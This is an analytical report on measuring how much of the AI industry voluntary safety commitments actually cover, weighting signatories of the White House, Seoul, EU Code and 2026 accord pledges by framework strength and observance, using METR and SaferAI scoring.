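# Adjusting Counts of Voluntary AI Safety Commitments for Their Strength and Observance

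## What a count of signatories measures

Adjusted coverage is an estimate of how much of the AI industry is actually covered by voluntary safety rules. It starts with the number of companies that signed a pledge, then gives each company less weight the less its pledge requires and the further its conduct has fallen short. The number of signatories is easy to find because governments publish lists of them and lead their announcements with the total. People often use that total as a measure of the share of the industry that works under safety rules.

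A voluntary regime is a set of safety commitments that companies are not legally required to accept. The best known are the commitments the White House obtained in 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025. Signing commits a company to quite different things in each.

### The regimes and their members

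Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple brought the number to 16 in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

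The founding text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight items. Companies promise to test their models for dangerous abilities with the help of outside experts (red-teaming), to work toward sharing information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promise to reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, research societal risks, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The text sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. Items that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than any released by mid-2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. This matters for counting because a company that never built such a model could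 sign and have to do very little under the testing and reporting items.

The Seoul commitments go further on paper. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy of the text in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, names the first 16 signatories. Nine had already signed the White House commitments, namely the seven companies of July 2023 plus Cohere and IBM. The other seven were xAI, Zhipu.ai, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gained more names on 7 February 2025. The news service MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, which brings the total to 20.

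Each of these companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework must set out thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain how the company will keep its models below them. If the company cannot keep a model below them, it has committed "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy that model at all. This pause commitment is the main reason the Seoul count is interesting. The company chooses the thresholds itself, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly, and it may withhold details if publishing them would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit.

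The Seoul signatories also reaffirmed a list of current best practices that is nearly identical to the eight White House commitments. Adding up signatures across the two sets of commitments therefore counts many promises twice.

The EU's AI Act places duties on every provider of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all such providers, while its Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and show by other means that it does, so a missing signature implies much less here than it would for the Seoul commitments. Signing is also a fairly light commitment. Under the European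 Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), even a potential future provider can sign, any signatory can withdraw at any time, and the EU's AI Office undertook to presume good faith where a new signatory had not yet put everything into practice.

Kroet (2025), reporting for Euronews, gave 26 initial signatories to the Code in August 2025. The European Commission listed 28 in April 2026 and 21 in September, not counting xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Between those two dates, eight names disappeared from the list, among them Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and one was added. The count fell by a quarter, but no large developer left and the set of leading models under the Code stayed the same.

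Two more regimes appeared in the autumn of 2026. In September, President Trump and six companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan 2026) reported that Microsoft and Amazon attended without signing. In November, ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration sponsored by President Macron of France. Google and Meta were not among them (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

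The table below shows which regimes each of ten developers has joined. It includes DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, because a table of only signatories would make every regime look better than it is.

| Company | White House 2023–24 | Seoul | EU Code (Sept 2026) | White House accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
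| DeepSeek | no | no | no | no | no |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Meta | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Mistral | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Nvidia | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| xAI | no | yes | safety chapter only | yes, through its parent SpaceX | no |

Of these ten companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed everything. Nine count as "under voluntary safety rules" when judged by the Seoul list, and four when judged by the Paris Call.

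### What a safety framework is

Companies that signed the Seoul promise agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company framework followed that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies. In most of them, the company names a dangerous ability and specifies the level, called a capability threshold, at which a model would need stronger protections. It then tests its models for that ability and commits to adding those protections once a model reaches the threshold.

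OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version METR quotes, shows how this works. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices (people with only basic relevant training) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could manage with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI may not then deploy the model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and it must have appropriate security controls in place while development continues. A higher threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards during development even if OpenAI has no plan to release the model.

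### The nominal coverage formula

Nominal coverage is the share of the industry that has signed, whatever the commitment requires. Write $N$ for the set of all companies under consideration, $S$ for those among them that signed, and $w_i$ for the weight of company $i$. Then

$$C_{\text{nominal}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i}{\sum_{i \in N} w_i}.$$

The weights may all equal one, which makes the formula a simple count of signatories. They may instead depend on each company's computing power or number of users, so that a large developer counts for more than a small one.

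The share of an industry that a pledge covers can depend heavily on how it is measured. Suppose there are three invented companies. Company A runs a popular chatbot on modest hardware, Company B is small in every respect, and Company C owns most of the computing power but sells little to the public. If A and B sign a pledge and C does not, the pledge covers two of the three companies and most public use, but less than half of the computing power.

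| Company | Signed | Equal weight | Share of compute | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | 15% | 80% |
| B | yes | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| C | no | 1 | 75% | 10% |
| **Nominal coverage** | | **67%** | **25%** | **90%** |

All three percentages are correct. The 25% is probably more relevant to worries about what the next and most powerful model might do, since training such a model takes a great deal of compute. If the worry is that the public will misuse today's products, the 90% is more useful. The 67% mainly measures how many firms the organisers persuaded.

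The denominator can affect the result as much as the weights do. Adding a fourth company that has not signed lowers the head count from 67% to 50%, though nobody has changed any policy. A bare total such as "16 companies" has no denominator, so a reader who wants a share has to decide who else belongs in $N$. By contrast, companies did drop off the EU list, and its head count fell by a quarter, but a compute-weighted figure would hardly have moved because those companies presumably hold a negligible part of the world's AI hardware.

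### From signature to effect

With better weights, counting signatures still takes each one at face value. There are several steps between signing a commitment and making a model safer, and a company can stop at any of them.

It may never publish the framework it promised; by December 2025, METR's count of published frameworks stood at 12, against 20 Seoul signatories.

A count of signatories treats all published safety frameworks alike, including those that require little. The wording of the frameworks varies a good deal. OpenAI's models above the High threshold "are required to have" safeguards, whereas xAI's document outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". METR found capability thresholds in 9 of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in 8. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are real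 harms but not the catastrophic ones that most of the others address.

A company may also publish a demanding framework and then not follow it. This concern predates the Seoul regime. At the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Researchers have since scored the White House signatories' conduct item by item, with uneven results. Promises with dates are much easier to check. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December 2026 the signatories of the Trump accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in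 place by 31 January 2027.

Last, the company may keep its promise but do nothing that it would not have done anyway. Several developers were already publishing frameworks in the months before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot have been the original cause for them. The AI Act would bind signatories of the EU Code even if they had not signed, and a California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A pledge's effect on a company's behaviour depends on what the company would have done without it, which nobody observes.

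Adjusting a count means scoring each signatory's commitment from 0 to 1 on strength and observance. Strength is how much the commitment, as written, requires of the company, and observance is how far the evidence shows that the company did what it committed to do. A signatory with low scores contributes only part of its weight to the numerator. Whether a company published a framework hardly needs a score, since anyone can look it up. A score for the pledge's effect is much needed, but it would be a different kind of estimate, and an adjusted count should not be presented as one.

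Governments are the heaviest users of the unadjusted number. When the UK government announced the Seoul commitments, it led with the 16 companies and stressed that they came from the US, China and the Middle East. This was a fair measure of reach. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, described the participation of both Chinese and American companies as particularly significant. The European Commission uses signatures to decide how it supervises providers. It concentrates on monitoring whether signatories adhere to the Code, and it has warned other providers that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

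The adjusted count helps people who have to decide whether voluntary rules are enough. That question arose from the start, because the companies that made commitments at the White House meant them to last until regulation covered the same issues. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department in 2024 about mandatory rules and whether the voluntary ones were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". A legislator weighing that reply would want to know what the 16 companies had committed to do and how many were doing it. Campaigners have similar questions. The French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth, and counting its ten signatories doesn't show how strong it is. Researchers could also use the adjusted count to estimate, for instance, how much of the world's frontier computing power belongs to companies that have promised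 to stop at a defined level of risk and whose records give some reason to believe them.

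## Deciding whether a thin commitment counts

Anthropic and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments, so each adds one to the total. By December 2025, Anthropic had a safety framework that named dangerous abilities and set conditions for halting work on a model, while Mistral had published no framework. A signature or framework is a thin commitment if it has few requirements that anyone could check or the company could break. Anyone calculating coverage has to decide how much a thin commitment should count.

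There are three options: count it like any other commitment, leave it out, or count it as a fraction of one. Let $c_i$ be the credit that company $i$ earns, between 0 and 1. Coverage is then

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i c_i}{\sum_{i \in N} w_i}.$$

Giving every signatory $c_i = 1$ produces nominal coverage. Under a minimum rule, a company gets $c_i = 1$ if the strength of its commitment, $s_i$, is at least $m$, and $c_i = 0$ otherwise. Under partial credit, $c_i = s_i$. The further discount for observance comes afterward, because nobody can judge whether a company kept a promise without first establishing what it promised.

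### Counting every signatory

One reason to count every signatory is that two people working from the same list of names will get the same number, without having to read frameworks or defend judgements about them. The count is also a fair measure of a pledge's reach across countries.

A signature is also arguably worth something before the company publishes a framework, because it gives governments and campaigners a public promise to hold the company to. Nvidia's record fits this. An earlier edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of what the Seoul signatories have published, placed Nvidia among the companies with no framework, and by December 2025 Nvidia had one. An analyst who had left Nvidia out of the count for that reason would have missed a commitment that was on its way. Nvidia might have published a framework without signing, though, so the example is only suggestive.

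An organiser can raise this count by asking for less. A pledge that requires nothing should attract more companies than one that requires a lot, so a bare total would make the weaker pledge look better. The total is accurate if it is labelled "signed", but people tend to drop the label, and a reader who hears that 20 companies have made safety commitments will probably think that 20 companies have limits on what they do. The total is best used as an upper bound on the number of signatories that have accepted such limits.

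### Requiring a minimum

In ordinary speech, a rule covers someone only if it requires or forbids them to do something. By that standard, a signatory without a framework isn't covered, because it has named no threshold or safeguard. A minimum rule keeps such companies out of the numerator and removes the reward for signing and then doing nothing.

The Seoul text required each signatory to publish a framework, so a company without one has failed on observance. It also has no framework whose strength can be scored. Deducting for both would penalize the same omission twice. It seems simplest to give the company zero for strength and leave observance unscored, because it has no thresholds to observe.

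The objection to any minimum is that a company that narrowly misses it gets no credit. Amazon's framework, as METR read it in December 2025, has eight of the nine elements METR looks for and lacks only conditions for halting development. If the minimum is all nine, Amazon gets a zero, the same as Mistral. A minimum also creates odd incentives, because a company just below it can qualify by adding a sentence, while one far below gains nothing from moderate improvement.

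One option is to take the minimum from the pledge itself. The Seoul text calls for thresholds and includes a commitment to pause, so an analyst who requires thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment is asking for what the companies agreed to. Amazon's framework falls short of that. The cutoff is still sharp, but it is better justified than one based on the analyst's preference. This approach fails when the pledge is itself thin, because the minimum is then easy to meet.

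### Giving partial credit

With partial credit, a slightly stronger framework earns a slightly higher score, so one clause can't move a company from no credit to full credit. Partial credit also uses more of the available information, since raters have already published percentage scores for many frameworks.

However, adding partial credits can give a misleading total. If ten signatories each earn a credit of 0.1 for a vague statement of principles, they count as much as one company with a full set of thresholds and a duty to stop, yet none of the ten would have to stop anything. Whether the credits should be added depends on the promise. Partial credit works fairly well for protecting model weights, because each company that improves its protection somewhat reduces the risk of theft somewhat. It works less well for a promise to halt, because a company that has made only a weak promise will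 probably go ahead.

A mixed rule handles both cases. Companies below a low floor get no credit, and those above it get credit in proportion to the strength of their written commitments. Marine scientists similarly grade ocean reserves by level of protection. For the Seoul regime, a sensible floor is a published framework that addresses severe risks. The floor still creates a jump in credit, but a much smaller one, because a company that just clears it earns a low score instead of full credit.

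### The 20 Seoul signatories under each rule

The December 2025 edition of METR's index lists 12 of the 20 signatories as having a published framework. Six of the other eight had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning AI that runs on the user's own phone or appliance.

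METR leaves IBM and Samsung out of its count of 12, which seems right. IBM's summary describes what the company already does, and that isn't a promise about a more dangerous model. Samsung did publish a framework, but it covers a different kind of system from the most capable models that the Seoul text is about. An analyst who counted both would get 14.

METR identifies nine common elements and shows which of the 12 remaining frameworks contain each. Nine frameworks have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. All but Naver's cover the security of model weights. Nine say when or how often the company will test its models, and seven commit to testing that tries to draw out a model's full abilities, so that the results don't understate the danger. All 12 contain safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability,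 and a procedure for updating the policy.

The table gives the three elements that correspond most closely to the Seoul promise, and the total that each company reaches across all nine.

| Company | Thresholds | Halting deployment | Halting development | Elements present, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| G42 | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
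| Meta | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| Amazon | yes | yes | no | 8 |
| Magic | yes | no | yes | 7 |
| xAI | yes | yes | no | 6 |
| Naver | no | yes | no | 5 |
| Nvidia | no | no | yes | 5 |
| Cohere | no | no | no | 4 |

Only six companies have a framework with every element: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Requiring a framework lowers the count from 20 signatories to 12, and requiring a complete one lowers it to 6.

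The last step doesn't depend on the minimum of nine elements, which may look harsh. Requiring only the three elements in the table leaves the same six companies. Relaxing those three does change the count. Dropping the condition on development adds Amazon and xAI, for a total of eight. Accepting any one of the three elements brings in every company except Cohere, for a total of eleven.

| Rule | Credit | Share of the 20 signatories |
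|---|---|---|
| Every signatory | 20 | 100% |
| Published framework | 12 | 60% |
| At least one of the three elements | 11 | 55% |
| Partial credit, one-ninth per element | 9.9 | 49% |
| Thresholds and halting deployment | 8 | 40% |
| All three elements (or all nine) | 6 | 30% |

The partial-credit figure is the total of the first table's last column, 89, divided by nine. It is a rough illustration and probably generous. Three of the nine elements appear in every framework, so a company gets a third of the marks for publishing almost any one. The elements also carry equal marks, so a procedure for updating the policy counts as much as a promise to halt development.

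METR recorded whether each element is present, not how demanding it is. Magic counts as having thresholds, for example, although its policy calls the capability levels "illustrative" and leaves the company to develop the detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models. The complete frameworks also differ in breadth. G42's initial list of dangerous abilities has two entries, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, while Google DeepMind's framework covers five areas, including harmful manipulation and misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The count of six therefore means only that six companies wrote something under every heading, and a rater who scored the wording would give them different scores.

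### Why the count needs a date

The counts of 20, 12 and 6 are for December 2025. The middle count was 11 in METR's earlier edition, which came out before Nvidia's framework. As of November 2026, METR had not updated its December 2025 comparison of the nine elements, although several of the frameworks it covers had changed.

The clearest example is Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's comparison used version 2.2. METR has since indexed version 3.0, which Anthropic published in February 2026, and four further revisions up to 3.4. Anyone who repeats the figure of six in late 2026 is partly describing a document that Anthropic has replaced.

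The halting elements are probably the most out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. These are four of the six companies with complete frameworks, so a new count that excluded them would leave only G42 and Microsoft. Two is the low end of the range, because METR marks only whether an element is present, and a weakened halting condition may still count.

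Evidence that companies have strengthened their frameworks is harder to find. The Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai, which signed at Seoul as Zhipu, still had no published framework, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. It doesn't grade the other four companies that had published nothing. Among companies that already had frameworks, it credited Meta, xAI and the three leading developers with fuller versions, so xAI might gain elements if METR read its framework again. None of this is a reason to change the count of 12 published frameworks, but there is good reason to doubt the count of 6 complete ones. A careful statement would be that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework and 6 had a complete one in December 2025, and that at least four of those six have since weakened a part that mattered to the count.

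### Frameworks about other risks

Cohere meets the minimum standard of having published a framework but fails nearly every stricter one. Its framework deals with harms such as malware rather than catastrophic risks, and METR found no thresholds or halting conditions in it. It does include security for model weights, safeguards on deployed models and a form of accountability.

There is a fair argument for counting Cohere's framework. A developer whose models are well short of the dangerous abilities may reasonably write a framework about the harms its products can do today. METR has drafted an example framework for "pre-frontier" AI, which suggests it sees a place for lighter documents. If the claim is about safety rules in general, Cohere has some and deserves partial credit.

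The Seoul commitments concern severe risks, though, and most people who quote the Seoul count have those in mind. For that purpose, Cohere's framework falls below the floor and should get zero credit or close to it, which reduces the count from 12 to 11. Nvidia's document is above the floor, with a modest score. It includes unlawful discrimination, but it also lists cyber offence, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it has a condition for halting development.

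### Good practice without a promise

A company may also behave reasonably well and promise nothing. Alibaba Cloud is the closest real example. It did not sign the Seoul commitments, and the Future of Life Institute found no published framework. Yet the panel gave it a slightly higher overall score than xAI, which has both a signature and a framework. Alibaba scored 0.87 and xAI 0.65, on a scale where 4.0 is an A, even though signing the Seoul commitments is one of the 37 indicators the panel considers. Both scores are poor, a D-minus for Alibaba and an F for xAI, so the comparison shows only that the order of companies by promise can differ from the order by practice.

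A count of companies covered by a voluntary regime should leave out a company that has made no commitment, even if it has a better record than one that has. Coverage means that a company has bound itself to something. A company with good habits but no commitment can drop those habits tomorrow without breaking its word, and outsiders would have no text to quote against it. Including it would also make the total impossible to interpret, because the total would mix promises with reputations. Someone who cares about outcomes will still object to leaving out the company with the better record, and the Index gives this objection some support, since it calls stated commitments an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice.

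The better solution is to publish good practice as its own figure beside coverage, and to report legally required practice separately too. The Institute attributes Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely to the Chinese regulatory environment. If so, the panel partly rewarded compliance with legal requirements, which belongs in a different column from voluntary practice.

### The White House accord of September 2026

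The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is a harder case, because it requires quite a lot in one respect and nothing in others. Its full title is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Executives from AMD and Palantir were among those who attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

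The text fits on a page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of controls:

1. Each company implements internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
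2. An internal team makes sure that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They wrote that it "may make sense" over time to turn these steps into law, and that their companies are committed to the steps whether or not the law requires them.

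The accord's lack of legal enforceability can't be a reason to exclude it, because the Seoul commitments are not enforceable either. Requiring enforceability would exclude every voluntary regime and make the count zero by definition. Many reports nevertheless stress the point. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump himself called it "morally binding". For a minimum, the test is whether the text requires anything that a company could visibly fail to do.

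The accord earns no credit under the Seoul minimum, because none of its four layers sets a capability threshold or names a condition under which a company must stop developing or deploying a model. A company that finds a problem must fix it but may continue in the meantime. The accord clearly includes two of METR's nine elements, accountability and a process for updating standards. It arguably includes two more, since the first layer implies some safeguards on deployed models and requires monitoring during both training and deployment. The four layers do not cover the theft of model weights or testing that draws out a model's full abilities.

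Six of the ten developers in the table of regimes above signed the accord, so its nominal coverage is 60%. If the minimum for counting a commitment includes stopping conditions, coverage falls to 0%. Giving one-ninth credit per element puts coverage between 13% and 27%, depending on whether the two arguable elements are counted.

On accountability, however, the accord is firmer than many frameworks. The Future of Life Institute complained that the frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits, and here six companies agreed to have an outside auditor report to a board committee. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the text neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and, for now, its own testing method. None of the four layers obliges the company to publish the findings, so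 an outsider could know that an audit had happened without knowing the result.

The accord has since become somewhat less vague. At a meeting with the administration on 3 December 2026, the companies agreed on the auditor and the minimum standards. CNA reported that by 31 December they would also form the internal team and announce a process for putting the controls in place. The promise on board committees was softer, since each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The accord now contains promises that someone could catch a signatory breaking, such as hiring an auditor by a given date. The commitment is therefore less thin than it was in September, though its four layers are the same.

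The government may add to the accord. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that on 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Clayton. Clayton has said that the government must make sure the accord's commitments lead to action, and that the force is considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The force has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027. Any duty that becomes mandatory would leave the voluntary count, even if the companies' conduct stayed the same.

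Only the accord's six signatories belong in the numerator, although its text purports to speak for companies "training and deploying frontier models". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) observes that this group is much larger than the six and that it remains to be seen whether the deployers will adopt the accord.

Four of the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already had frameworks with all nine elements in December 2025. Adding the accord's credit to their Seoul credit would count their accountability provisions twice. An analyst who combines the regimes should credit each company once per element, under whichever commitment is stronger. Counted this way, the accord mainly adds outside audits, and Nvidia and xAI, whose frameworks had the most gaps among the six, stand to gain most. As of 3 December 2026, that gain depended on promises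 whose first deadline was four weeks away.

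## Scoring the strength of a safety framework

Distinguishing between the six frameworks that are complete in METR's comparison requires scoring their wording. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored the wording of all 12 frameworks that METR compared. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives each company a percentage, from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, and includes the marks and reasoning behind it.

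### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI bases its ratings only on the framework itself. Its first ratings, in October 2024, also drew on research papers and on model cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's tests and limits. The researchers dropped those sources partly because a model card may record only what a company did once, while a framework commits the company to keep doing it. For example, Anthropic published research in 2022 in which testers looked for unforeseen dangers, but it scores 0% for that practice because its framework doesn't commit it to continuing such tests. The researchers also wanted to stop large companies from scoring higher just because they publish more.

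The researchers mark each framework against 65 criteria. They took these from a risk-management scheme that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and colleagues had proposed earlier, which adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** which dangers the company looks for, and how it works out the steps by which each could lead to harm.
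- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company will accept, which measurable signs would show that a model is near that limit, and what protections must then be in place.
- **Risk treatment:** the protections themselves, such as security for model weights and safeguards against misuse, and checks that they still work.
- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and what auditors, the board and the public get to see.

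Each criterion has a checklist and is scored 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 25% for limited detail, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps and 100% for an exemplary one. The steps between scores are smaller at the ends of the scale because the researchers thought distinguishing no mention from a bare mention required more precision than distinguishing two middling answers.

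One researcher gave the initial marks for the first three dimensions, and another gave those for governance. Two more then checked all 780 marks for sound reasoning and consistency between companies. For each mark, the team published the passages it relied on, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

The overall score is a weighted average. If $x_{ik}$ is company $i$'s mark on criterion $k$, and $v_k$ is that criterion's share of the total weight, then

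$$s_i = \sum_k v_k x_{ik}.$$

In a few exceptions, a company can earn the marks in either of two ways, and SaferAI takes the better result. For instance, strong outside verification of a company's security can substitute for a detailed public description of it.

### From Amazon's text to Amazon's score

Risk tolerance is the most risk that a company is willing to accept. Ideally, for SaferAI, a company states it as the probability of a given amount of harm, such as a less than 1% chance of causing more than $500 million in damage in a year. SaferAI scores how close a framework comes to this on three equally weighted criteria. These are whether the company defines its tolerance in words, whether it attaches probabilities to the scenarios it describes, and whether it puts numbers on both probability and severity.

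Amazon's framework never states a risk tolerance, but the raters reasoned that its capability thresholds imply one and gave it 25% on the first criterion. They quoted its description of capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks" and its threshold for weapons of mass destruction, which is a model that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy one. They suggested that Amazon state the maximum risk it would accept in each area, separately from its thresholds. Amazon got 0% on the other two criteria because it gave no probabilities or numbers.

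The three marks average 8%, and this average counts for four-fifths of the score for risk tolerance. The other fifth depends on how the company chose its tolerance, including whether it consulted the public or regulators, and Amazon got 0% for that. Its score for risk tolerance is therefore 7%. Risk tolerance counts for 35% of the analysis dimension. The other 65% covers how the company turns its tolerance into working thresholds and safeguards, where Amazon scored 22%. Amazon's score for the whole dimension is 16%, allowing for rounding.

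Among the other companies, Meta got 75% on the first criterion because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it means to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50% because it gave a figure for certain attacks (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but set no tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind got 10% because it refers to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

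If Amazon rewrote this passage to Meta's standard, its mark on the criterion would triple, but its overall score would rise by only about 1.2 points. Because there are 65 criteria, nearly every sentence has little effect on the overall score, even if it is very important. The criterion for a promise to halt carries 3.25% of the total weight, so a company that scored 50% on it, as Anthropic did, could delete the promise and lose less than two points.

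That is far too little weight for an analyst of the Seoul regime, since the pause commitment is the most demanding promise its signatories made. SaferAI published all its marks and weights, so the analyst can give halting more weight or report its score separately. Either seems better than using the overall percentage unchanged.

### When "may" replaces "will"

SaferAI gives a lower mark when a company writes that it "may consider" a step than when it writes that it will take the step. A framework is supposed to settle in advance what the company will do, so that its own staff, regulators and the public can check whether it does. If a company says only that it "may" take a step, it can skip the step and still keep its word.

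A company can also keep discretion in ways other than its choice of verb. OpenAI's framework leaves all final decisions to its leadership, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Other companies' promises depend on what competitors do. The Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival developed the same dangerous ability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a Meta model could fall outside it if a rival's model were equally dangerous.

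Companies also promise to work out safeguards later. Google DeepMind says in its framework that it is researching approaches for models that might pursue aims of their own, which gives outsiders nothing to assess yet. Measures against losing control of a model are the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%.

There is a reasonable case for flexibility, since nobody knows yet which safeguards will work on models that haven't been built. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker protections. Stelling and colleagues accept that loose wording may suit a document meant to help a company develop its own practices, but they think it is a more serious problem when outsiders use the document to hold the company to account.

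Coverage is a claim about accountability, so an analyst calculating it should discount a hedged promise even if the hedge was sensible.

Hedged wording is still an imperfect measure of a framework's weakness. xAI's framework says that the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". SaferAI calls this heavily hedged, yet gave it 50% for halting, the highest score any company received on that criterion and the same as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It gave G42 and Microsoft 25% and Google DeepMind 10%.

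METR reached almost the opposite result, finding a condition for halting development in the frameworks of G42, Microsoft and Google DeepMind but not in xAI's. The two organisations' criteria differed slightly, since SaferAI's covers development and deployment together and also how the company would withdraw a model. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Anyone who needs to know which companies have promised to stop will need to read the passages themselves.

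### The scores

The table gives each company's overall score and its scores in the four dimensions. The last column divides the overall score by the peer ceiling of 54%, which is the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the rated companies on every criterion.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall | Share of peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
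| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | **34%** | 63% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | **33%** | 61% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | **24%** | 44% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | **21%** | 39% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | **20%** | 37% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | **18%** | 33% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | **18%** | 33% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | **16%** | 30% |
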